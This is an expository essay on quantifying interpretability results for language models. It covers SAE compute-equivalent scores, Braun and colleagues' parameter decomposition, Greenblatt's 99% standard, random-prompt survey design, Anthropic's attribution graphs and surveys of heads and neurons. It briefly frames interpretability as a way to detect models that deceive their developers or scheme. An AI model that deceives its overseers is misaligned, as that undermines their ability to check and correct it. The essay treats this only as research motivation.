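Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the stream, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, measured against a baseline that replaces the stream with zeros. That baseline is very lenient because zeroing the stream erases nearly everything the model has computed up to that layer.

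*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, argues that the same problem affects most published SAE scores. Bushnaq extrapolated from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, and concluded that inserting one of the best SAEs into the residual stream usually leaves a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's compute. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but a linear scale shows them as equal. Papers also don't always give the original and baseline losses needed to convert the score. One reply gave an example in which the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE inserted and 13 with the activations replaced by zeros. The SAE then recovers about 91% of the loss, even though it raises the model's loss by a whole nat.

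Bushnaq's figures are estimates, and he found most papers' scores hard to convert. The best result he knew of was the 10% for GPT-4, and he guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%. Each figure is for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a circuit through SAE features requires inserting several SAEs, which could degrade the model further.

A larger dictionary may not close the gap. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how reconstruction error on GPT-4 depends on the number of features and how many are active at once. One term does not shrink as features are added. With 32 active features, it is about 0.20, so by this fit a fifth of the variation in the layer's activity would remain unreconstructed however large the dictionary. With 256, it is still about 0.17. The unreconstructed part probably affects the model's output, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*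 found that the part of the error that researchers can't predict linearly causes a proportional share of the added loss, even though it contains fewer undiscovered features than the rest.

The compute measure is harder to use than loss recovered. In the exchange with Gao, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the baseline of zeros "pretty sketchy" but warned that scaling laws are hard to estimate precisely enough for the conversion. His colleague Arthur Conmy objected that the calculation takes too many resources, since it requires information about smaller models as well as the SAE. Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the one under study and that many model families already include them.

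A share of compute also differs from a share of skills. Under the Quantization Hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues, the number of skills a model has learned grows in proportion to its size. If training data grows in step with size, compute grows with the square of size. A model with 10% of the compute would then be about 32% as large and have about 32% of the skills. The hypothesis may be false, but the calculation shows why the GPT-4 result doesn't mean "10% of what GPT-4 does".

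Two models with the same average loss can also be bad at different things. An SAE might damage a simple skill and leave a rare one intact, so GPT-4 with an SAE inserted need not have the same skills as GPT-4 had a tenth of the way through training. Someone replying in Bushnaq's thread suggested comparing a model's exam scores by subject with and without an SAE, which would show more directly what the model loses.

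### A score for a whole small model

Braun and colleagues applied the measure to their four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They had split every weight matrix except the embeddings into simple subcomponents. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, estimates how important each one is at each position in the text. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there should not change the model's output, and 1 means that removing it should change the output.

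To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask, a number that can take any value from the subcomponent's importance up to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. Training lowers the importances while keeping the output close to the original model's, both for random masks and for masks that an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible. The scores below leave out the remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

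| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered | Loss recovered, from a baseline of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| Every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.8% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% | 97.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 95.2% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% | 95.0% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% | 94.2% |
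| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 93.5% |

*The baseline of 7.5 nats is illustrative, and the last column follows from it. The other figures are from Braun and colleagues.*

Keeping only the most important subcomponents gives a loss of 3.02. This recovers 93.5% of the loss, since (7.5 − 3.02) / (7.5 − 2.71) = 0.935, but only 8.0% of the training compute. The original model reached the same loss after 8% of its training, and the remaining 92% lowered the loss by another 0.31 nats, to 2.71.

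With every subcomponent on, the model runs on nearly its original weights, so the score of 82.4% doesn't reflect any simplification. The missing 17.6% comes from a loss difference of just 0.01 nats. The loss curve is so flat near the end of training that small measurement errors can change the score considerably.

The random masks also leave subcomponents with importance 0 half on, on average, so the 26.9% depends partly on subcomponents that the method has marked as unnecessary. Switching these off is a better test of whether the selected subcomponents are enough, and the rows for those tests show a recovery of 8.0–11.8%.

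Braun and colleagues know of only one other published figure for this measure, the one for GPT-4. They call their own result favourable by comparison because it covers nearly all of a model's weight matrices rather than one layer's activity. The comparison is loose, though, because GPT-4 is much larger, and a tenth of its training compute would still produce a far more capable model than anything with 67 million parameters. The GPT-4 figure may also use the stricter definition, which takes into account that a model trained from scratch might need less compute.

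Masks chosen to do damage give a much worse result. Starting from the finished decomposition, Braun and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the masks within the permitted range, so it could interfere with each subcomponent only to the extent that the subcomponent was supposed to be unnecessary. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original model's on 128 passages. After 20 steps of optimisation, the divergence was 0.83 nats and the model's text still made some sense. The divergence rose to 1.35 nats after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8 nats.

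So some combinations of the supposedly unnecessary pieces can destroy the model's output. This does not prove that the original model uses them. Many subcomponents interact slightly with any given input, and an optimiser may be able to make these small effects add up when they would normally cancel. Braun and colleagues say that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but they have not settled how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

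Like the loss-recovered scores of SAEs, all of these figures measure reconstruction rather than human understanding. To check separately whether people could interpret the subcomponents, Braun and colleagues gave a language model several inputs on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents did about as well on this test as transcoder features trained one layer at a time. The test shows that a subcomponent responds to a recognisable kind of input, but it does not show that a person's description of the subcomponent would reproduce what it does.

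Descriptions can easily be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responds to every "stop", because the method penalized false alarms too lightly. In the 2023 debate, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed choosing SAE features at random, having people write the best English explanations they could, and measuring how much compute those explanations recover.

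### Whether an explanation needs to recover 99%

Greenblatt had already proposed a demanding standard in August 2023, in comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023). He thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to meet it to be useful for questions such as whether a model is deceiving its developers. If researchers divided a model into parts and picked one at random, they should almost always be able to explain 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training had applied to that part, and the remaining 10% should not be predictably more important. Roughly, this means they could build an AI that worked as well as the original would have if trained with 90% of the compute.

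Greenblatt expected this to require recovering well above 99% of the loss. The table for the 67-million-parameter model supports his expectation, since recovering 99.8% of the loss corresponds to only 82.4% of the training compute.

Explanations that each meet the standard could still miss it when combined. In the same model, an explanation of one matrix that added 0.005 nats to the loss would recover roughly 90% of the compute. If explanations of all 24 decomposed matrices each added that much, and the errors summed, the loss would rise to 2.83 and the combined explanation would recover about 30%.

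The explanation would also be very long. Greenblatt thought it might be up to 1,000 times shorter than the model, because people can describe things using concepts they already have. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated a minimum of 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

He considered existing work very far from this. For example, researchers studying curve detectors, a group of neurons in an image model that respond to curved lines, had explained about 50% of the loss, which he thought was probably well under 10% of the bits.

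In the December debate, Greenblatt applied the same reasoning to GPT-4. He estimated that an explanation would perform no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovered less than 98% of the loss on web text, measured against a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs. He added that he should double-check the numbers. An explanation that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that were never a safety concern. He thought about 99% was necessary, and Shlegeris suggested it might take "many nines of reliability".

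Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but was not convinced that explanations need to recover close to 99%. He thought it might be enough to know the gist, or an important part, of how a model does something. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, and said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if 99% were necessary.

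He also questioned whether the average was the right measure. He argued that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. In support, he recalled Michaud and colleagues' finding that larger models differ mainly in having more tokens with near-zero loss. But they studied much smaller models, and they also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several points as models grew.

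If Nanda is right, researchers could study tasks where the larger model is much better instead of average loss. Conmy made this argument in a comment on the debate, and Greenblatt partly agreed. If GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on some programming problems, an explanation that preserves 80% of GPT-4's accuracy must include something that GPT-3.5 lacks. But Greenblatt expected preserving that much accuracy to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text. Shlegeris had proposed a similar test, and he and Greenblatt doubted that anyone could pass it with the methods of the time.

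Nanda also objected that ablation itself does damage, though Shlegeris doubted that this explained the low scores. The compute measure makes this disagreement matter more. In the 67-million-parameter model, if disruption from the replacement added 0.13 nats of loss, a perfect explanation would score 26.9% instead of 100%.

The necessary level depends on what the explanation is for. Nanda accepted that a bar of around 99.9% might be needed to prove a model safe by listing all its features and finding no deceptive ones. A far less complete explanation can still help someone fix a particular fault. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* nevertheless argues for aiming at full mechanistic understanding, because it makes it much easier to tell hypotheses apart when a model's outward behaviour doesn't help to do so, for instance when the model may be scheming.

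Recovering 99% of the loss is not a special threshold, because the percentage depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 7.5 nats, an explanation that recovered 99% of the small model's loss would leave the loss at 2.76 nats, which corresponds to between 26.9% and 82.4% of the training compute.

Greenblatt's requirement that the parts be chosen at random does not depend on any of these scales. In his August comments, he complained that published explanations performed worse than much smaller models even though researchers had picked which parts to explain. He wrote that decent scores on randomly selected parts would have brought the field much closer to his standard, even if each explanation took a lot of work.

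## Sampling prompts at random

Researchers could estimate how much of a model's ordinary behaviour they can explain by drawing prompts at random and trying to explain the model's predictions on them. Greenblatt demanded the same random selection for a model's parts. Nobody appears to have published a complete survey of random prompts, though several studies include some of the steps.

### The steps of a survey

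1. Choose the source of text, such as a company's logs or The Pile. This fixes what the result is a fraction of.
2. Draw prompts at random, and in each one draw at random the token whose prediction someone will explain.
3. Write down what counts as a success before anyone sees the prompts.
4. Give each case to an analyst, with the same tools and the same time limit throughout.
5. Test each explanation on new inputs, using predictions that the analyst recorded beforehand.
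6. Count every case in the total, including failures and cases the analyst abandoned.

If researchers pick documents with equal probability and then take one token from each, a token in a 100-token document is 100 times as likely to be sampled as one in a 10,000-token document. Picking documents with probability proportional to their length gives every token the same chance. Taking many tokens from the same document saves effort, but neighbouring tokens tend to involve the same mechanisms, so 100 tokens from five documents give less information about the model than 100 tokens from 100 documents.

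The criterion for counting a prompt as understood could change the result more than anything else. Identifying which words in a prompt mattered is much easier than describing the model's intermediate steps, and predicting its answers to altered prompts is harder still. A strict criterion might require the analyst to name the steps and then predict the model's output on at least eight of ten altered prompts. Without a written rule, analysts will be tempted to accept whatever their explanations achieved. A second analyst should grade each case without seeing the first one's verdict.

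Leaving out unfinished cases inflates the success rate. Suppose analysts explain 25 of 100 prompts, fail on 55 and run out of time on 20. The success rate is 25%, but it rises to 31% if the report drops the 20 unfinished cases. If the analysts had had time to finish those cases, the rate could have been between 25% and 45%.

### How precise the answer would be

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate:

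(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 25 of 100 | 25% | 17.5% to 34% |
| 100 of 400 | 25% | 21% to 29% |

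Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many prompts. With only twenty prompts, researchers cannot tell whether they understand a model's behaviour on one prompt in eight or on nearly half.

If researchers can't explain any of 100 randomly sampled prompts, that is good evidence that they could explain less than about 3% of all prompts. If the true rate were 3%, they would fail on all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

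These calculations account only for sampling error. Lenient grading would bias the estimate however many prompts were sampled. A simple random sample will also usually miss rare behaviours, since 100 prompts have only a 1% chance of including something that happens once in 10,000. Researchers concerned about a particular danger would have to oversample the prompts likely to elicit it, then correct for this with inverse-probability weights.

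### Anthropic's figure of about a quarter

The best-known success rate comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", adding that the share is difficult to quantify precisely. They do not say how many prompts they tried, how they chose them, or what made an insight satisfying. The figure could mean 5 of 20 or 250 of 1,000. Even if the number were known, a confidence interval would mean little unless they had drawn the prompts at random.

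It is also unclear which way the choice of prompts biases the figure. The published cases include two-step factual questions, rhyming poems and refusals of harmful requests. These are probably harder to explain than the completion of a stock phrase, but tidier than most ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues call the cases they highlight "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by the limits of their tools.

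They add that even the successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On a typical prompt, many of the active features have basic, obvious roles, such as registering that the text is about numbers, and the case studies focus on the rest. A prompt counted as a success may therefore score well below 1 in the formula for U. If researchers had some insight into a quarter of prompts, and each explanation covered a fifth of the relevant computation, the understood share would be 5%.

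A failure can be ambiguous too. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the others, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned ahead. Either way, a survey would have to count those poems as unexplained until someone found out how the model wrote them.

Lindsey and colleagues did follow one of the steps listed above, labelling and grouping the features before they tested the effects of changing them. They estimate that when the method works, the overall picture of a prompt usually becomes clear within one to two hours, and validation takes further time. At that rate, a survey of 100 prompts would take analysts 100 to 200 hours before any testing.

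### Building and scoring an attribution graph

The insights in Anthropic's study come from attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder to rewrite the model's MLP activity as features. They add error nodes for the activity that the features don't reproduce, and keep the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt. The rewritten model therefore gives the same output as the original on that prompt.

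Fixing the attention patterns also reduces the direct effect of one feature on another to a simple multiplication, and this effect becomes an edge in the graph. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt has edges from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Other edges lead straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

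Ameisen and colleagues score graphs automatically by measuring how much influence passes through features rather than error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then A² gives the strength of all two-step paths between nodes, A³ gives all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum:

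B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entries for the output token give each node's total influence on the prediction.

The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error node. Suppose a prompt token feeds one feature, that feature feeds a second, and the second feeds the output, with error nodes supplying 20% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

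Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the largest cross-layer transcoder on their 18-layer model, alongside a graph they present as representative. Transcoders that each replace only one MLP layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The similar completeness and much lower replacement score fit the example above, since single-layer transcoders produce longer chains of features, which have more chances to encounter an error.

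Ameisen and colleagues' evaluation set resembles the start of a random survey. It consists of 260 short passages from The Pile, with target tokens drawn at random after a filter removed trivial ones. In one passage the model has to predict "coupled" after a patent's description of an optical fibre, and in another it has to predict "luck" after "Good" in film dialogue. Ameisen and colleagues published a random selection of the attribution graphs for these passages but did not report how many an analyst could explain.

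A full graph can have millions of edges, so people work with a pruned version that keeps only the most influential nodes. Pruned nodes count as errors. The table shows the effect of pruning on one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

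Analysts simplify further by grouping related features and leaving out the obvious ones. Ameisen and colleagues do not score these simplified diagrams, because they often omit parts that are necessary but boring. The published scores therefore apply to graphs with far more detail than the explanations people read. Every feature also counts fully towards the scores, even if an analyst has mislabelled it.

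Error nodes can make a graph useless even when the average score is respectable. When someone used scrambled spelling and capital letters to disguise a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors (2025), from several laboratories, rebuilt the method on open models and found the same problem in many graphs. They also describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. A survey should therefore test explanations on new inputs.

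### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the rewritten model, which may reach the same output as the original through different computations. Researchers check the graph by suppressing or amplifying a group of features in the original model and seeing whether the effects match the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas example and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

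In broader tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly.

They then made the same small changes to the original and rewritten models. One layer later, the two models had responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew much larger over the following layers. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though larger dictionaries generally improve completeness, so a better graph score does not guarantee a more accurate account of the original model.

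Some perturbation tests are almost impossible to fail. When the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights that researchers used to draw the edge between them. The effects further along the chain, especially on the output, are the informative results.

Researchers also have some freedom in how they run the tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Switching a feature off is often not enough to change the output much, so they have to set it to a negative multiple of its original activity. These choices are reasonable when exploring a mechanism, but a survey would need to fix them in advance. Otherwise, analysts could keep adjusting the test until the result agreed with their explanation.

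### What fixed attention patterns leave out

The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not how the model located it, which is the central step in induction.

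The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model correctly chose B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of features at the "B" in the question, but the graph didn't show how the model picked that option.

Neither failure necessarily lowers the completeness score, which penalises error nodes but does not account for unexplained attention. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is the crucial step on a wide variety of prompts. If so, a random sample would contain many graphs that look nearly complete but explain very little.

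Four months later, the same team published a way to explain attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes to decide how strongly one token attends to another. If sparse autoencoders describe the model's activity at both tokens, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

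score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

where aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the current token, bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the token it might attend to, vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions, and W is a matrix specific to the head. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so that researchers know which heads to examine.

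For "Aunt Sally", this revealed two stages. When the model reads "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding title and record that "Sally" is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to those of aunts or uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for such names from the attention calculation in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead.

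On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a feature that marks correct answers. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature at option B and added it to another option, the model's choice changed accordingly. They could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from the question.

The method has other gaps. It explains each token's score separately, but a head's final attention depends on how the scores of all the tokens compare, and the method does not yet automatically identify which tokens were outscored and why. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also ignores position, which would matter if the passage mentioned two aunts. Influence through the MLP layers was linear in the earlier graphs, but it is not when the features come from these autoencoders, so an explanation may apply only very close to the original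 prompt.

Other researchers have since built graphs with interpretable nodes for both attention and MLP layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate these graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. But Kamath and colleagues report case studies without a success rate, so it is hard to estimate how much explaining attention would raise Anthropic's figure of a quarter.

### Circuits for single questions

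Attribution graphs depend on how well the transcoder imitates the model. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, avoid this dependence by searching the original model's attention heads and MLP layers for a circuit that reproduces its response to one prompt. They tested the method on several datasets, including MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The MMLU questions were not written to suit interpretability methods, so they are closer to a realistic sample than templates about John and Mary.

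The usual faithfulness formula becomes unstable on single questions. It divides by the difference between the model's performance on the original question and on an altered version without the key information, and this difference is sometimes tiny. Wu and Barez therefore use a different score:

score = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1)

Here m is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. G is the full model run on the original question, G′ is the full model run on the altered question, and C is the circuit. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model exactly, and its score falls equally if it does better or worse than the model by the same amount.

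On one marketing question, m was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the altered question and 0.10 for a circuit with 5,000 connections. The circuit favoured the right answer and the model did not. The usual formula still gave the circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, whereas the new score was 0.

Ordinary search methods did badly on these questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections at this level of detail, a leading method needed about 100,000 of them to beat a random selection on astronomy questions from MMLU. Wu and Barez noticed that when a search on a prompt failed, a search on a paraphrase sometimes found a good circuit for the original prompt. They developed a best-of-N search, which generates many candidate circuits and keeps the best. On average, a circuit found this way with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question.

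In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 1.3% of the connections is still about 5,000, and nobody has described what each one does. The 60% is an average recovery score, not the share of questions the method explained. Picking the best of many candidates also favours circuits that happen to give the right output on that one question. Testing the chosen circuit on rewordings of the question that were not used in the search would show how much of the 60% reflects the model's mechanism.

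### Success rates since March 2025

No later study appears to give a success rate for feature-level explanations of randomly chosen prompts. The nearest equivalent is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), in which Tan, Zhang and colleagues collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. They sampled at random from three of the benchmarks (instruction following, agentic tasks and mathematics) and ran all of the fourth (coding). To explain why the model preferred a wrong token to a right one in each failure, they traced the difference between the two logits back through the layers to the words of the prompt.

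Tan and colleagues included only failures with a clear first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on course. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. Depending on the benchmark, 17.0% to 40.7% of failures qualified, or about 196 in all. They then sorted these cases by whether the cause was visible in a heat map of the prompt, only in a graph of the layers, or in neither. Two authors independently checked the results.

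On three of the benchmarks, the heat map alone revealed a cause in most qualifying cases. A large share of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. The analysis gave no indication of how it had tried to calculate the power.

The success rate is lower when measured against all the failures Tan and colleagues collected, because only 21% of them qualified for analysis. Some of the others may be explicable, but not as the result of one wrong token. The criterion for a successful explanation was also fairly lenient. When a model used a comma after being told not to, the explanation was that it had given too little weight to the word "commas" in the instructions. That is useful for debugging, but it doesn't explain why the model underweighted the word.

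Automation has made larger surveys affordable. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model label and group the features in a graph. This cost about five cents per small graph, and a researcher would need an hour or two to do the same work. The program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions built like the Dallas example. The result is impressive, but researchers already knew to look for this mechanism, so it is little evidence about other prompts. *ADAG* (2026), another system for describing graphs automatically, was also tested on chosen tasks, including questions about capitals and harmful medical advice.

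Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, after filtering out very predictable tokens and common function words. A second language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers looked at the top ten and judged two interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. This does not mean that only 2 in 1,000 graphs can be explained, because nobody examined the other 990 and a graph can be easy to explain without being interesting.

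A similar pipeline could produce a real estimate if analysts also checked a random selection of the cases that the program rated poorly. Suppose the program judged that it had explained 400 of 1,000 random prompts. Analysts could check 50 of these and 50 of the remaining 600. If they accepted 30 explanations from the first group and found adequate explanations for 5 prompts in the second, the estimate would be (400 × 30/50 + 600 × 5/50) / 1,000 = 30%. The program would not have to be reliable, because the analysts' verdicts would correct for both the prompts it wrongly counted as explained and those it wrongly counted as unexplained. Patel and colleagues' program does make mistakes. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier researchers had found by hand.

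## Sampling heads, neurons and features

A survey of a model's components can start from a complete list, whereas a survey of prompts depends on which text is chosen. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, which researchers can number and sample at random. Every component then has a known chance of selection, including those that nobody has found interesting. There are few enough heads that researchers can examine all of them instead of sampling.

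### Attention heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by hand. They first trained an SAE on the combined output of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. Each feature's direction consists of 12 blocks of numbers, one per head, and the length of a block indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of feature i written by head k = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

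where dᵢₖ is the block for head k. For each head, one of the researchers looked at the ten features with the largest shares. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related, which suggests a single role. The other 130 heads, or 90%, seemed to perform at least two different tasks.

The team checked one of these 130 heads, head 2 in layer 10, without relying on features. It seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. The team wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 2 changed the loss most on both tasks.

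The 90% is still a rough figure. Ten features may not reveal a head's minor roles, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single role. A head could also be wrongly judged to have several roles, because its one role may be too abstract to recognise from ten features. The features describe only what a head writes, and Kissane and colleagues left open what determines where heads attend.

Closer study of a few heads shows why a quick look can mislead. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across ordinary text and applies it to four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues had already examined one of these heads in their study of line breaks, where it helped to measure line width. On ordinary text, it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. These three unrelated behaviours accounted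 for most of the examples the researchers saw.

A second head came from the earlier work on multiple-choice questions, where it picks out the correct answer. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, in dialogue as well as in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues guess that this is a single role, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test. The features involved in different cases do not overlap, so another analyst could reasonably count several roles.

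A third head attends to the odd one out. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities were all in one country, when one of them was foreign. The head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. In ordinary text the pattern was far less clear, and some of the head's examples did not involve places. Testing only the constructed sentences would have made this head seem almost fully explained. Because the researchers chose which four heads to study, their results do not give a success rate.

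Automated surveys can cover many more heads. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) separately labelled the three strongest directions in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. In one head, one direction linked holiday words such as "pumpkin" to seasonal events such as "Halloween", but other directions tracked position, which a single label for the head would have missed.

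Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked at where heads attend, using all 1,664 heads in four models. They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and had a language model write a short Python program to predict it from the text alone. The score compares the head's attention weights, A, with the program's, Â:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

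where the sums run over all pairs of tokens. They then tried the programs written for other heads as well and kept the best match for each head. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B, although an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two.

These scores look high for a whole population of heads, but a program can score well without describing what a head does. Many of GPT-2 small's heads matched programs that mainly attend to the first token, which heads often seem to attend to when they have nothing to contribute. Suppose a head attends to the first token at four positions in five and does its work at the fifth. A program that always chooses the first token would score 0.8 / 1.2 = 67% and miss all of that work. For 96% of GPT-2 small's heads, the best program was not the one written for that head, which also seems to suggest that a program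 can score well without describing the head.

### Neurons and features

Neurons are too numerous to inspect by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 generated a short explanation of each neuron from passages that activated it, then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone. Each explanation's score measured how well these predictions correlated with the real activity.

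Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A score of 0.8 means only that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour when it is most active, and OpenAI found most of the neurons scoring at least 0.8 "not very interesting".

The 0.3% is the success rate of one method, at one threshold, with a model that is now old, so it isn't an upper limit on the share of neurons that people could understand. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and its scores rose when it looked for counterexamples and revised its answers. Short explanations also suit neurons with one role much better than polysemantic ones.

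In surveys of this kind, a much larger share of features than of neurons is judged interpretable. Kissane and colleagues drew 30 features at random from each layer of GPT-2 small, leaving out those that were never active, and judged by eye whether each was interpretable. On average 80% were, and individual layers ranged from 60% to 97%. The average was 89% in the first six layers and 71% in the last six. With 30 features per layer, the figure for any one layer could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

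The same team found that, in the same attention layers, 10% of heads seemed to have a single role and 80% of features were interpretable. Both results can be true because a head needed ten related features to count as having a single role, while a feature only had to make sense on its own. The 80% is also a share of the SAE dictionary, which is an incomplete copy of the layer. These SAEs recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, relative to replacing the layer's output with zeros.

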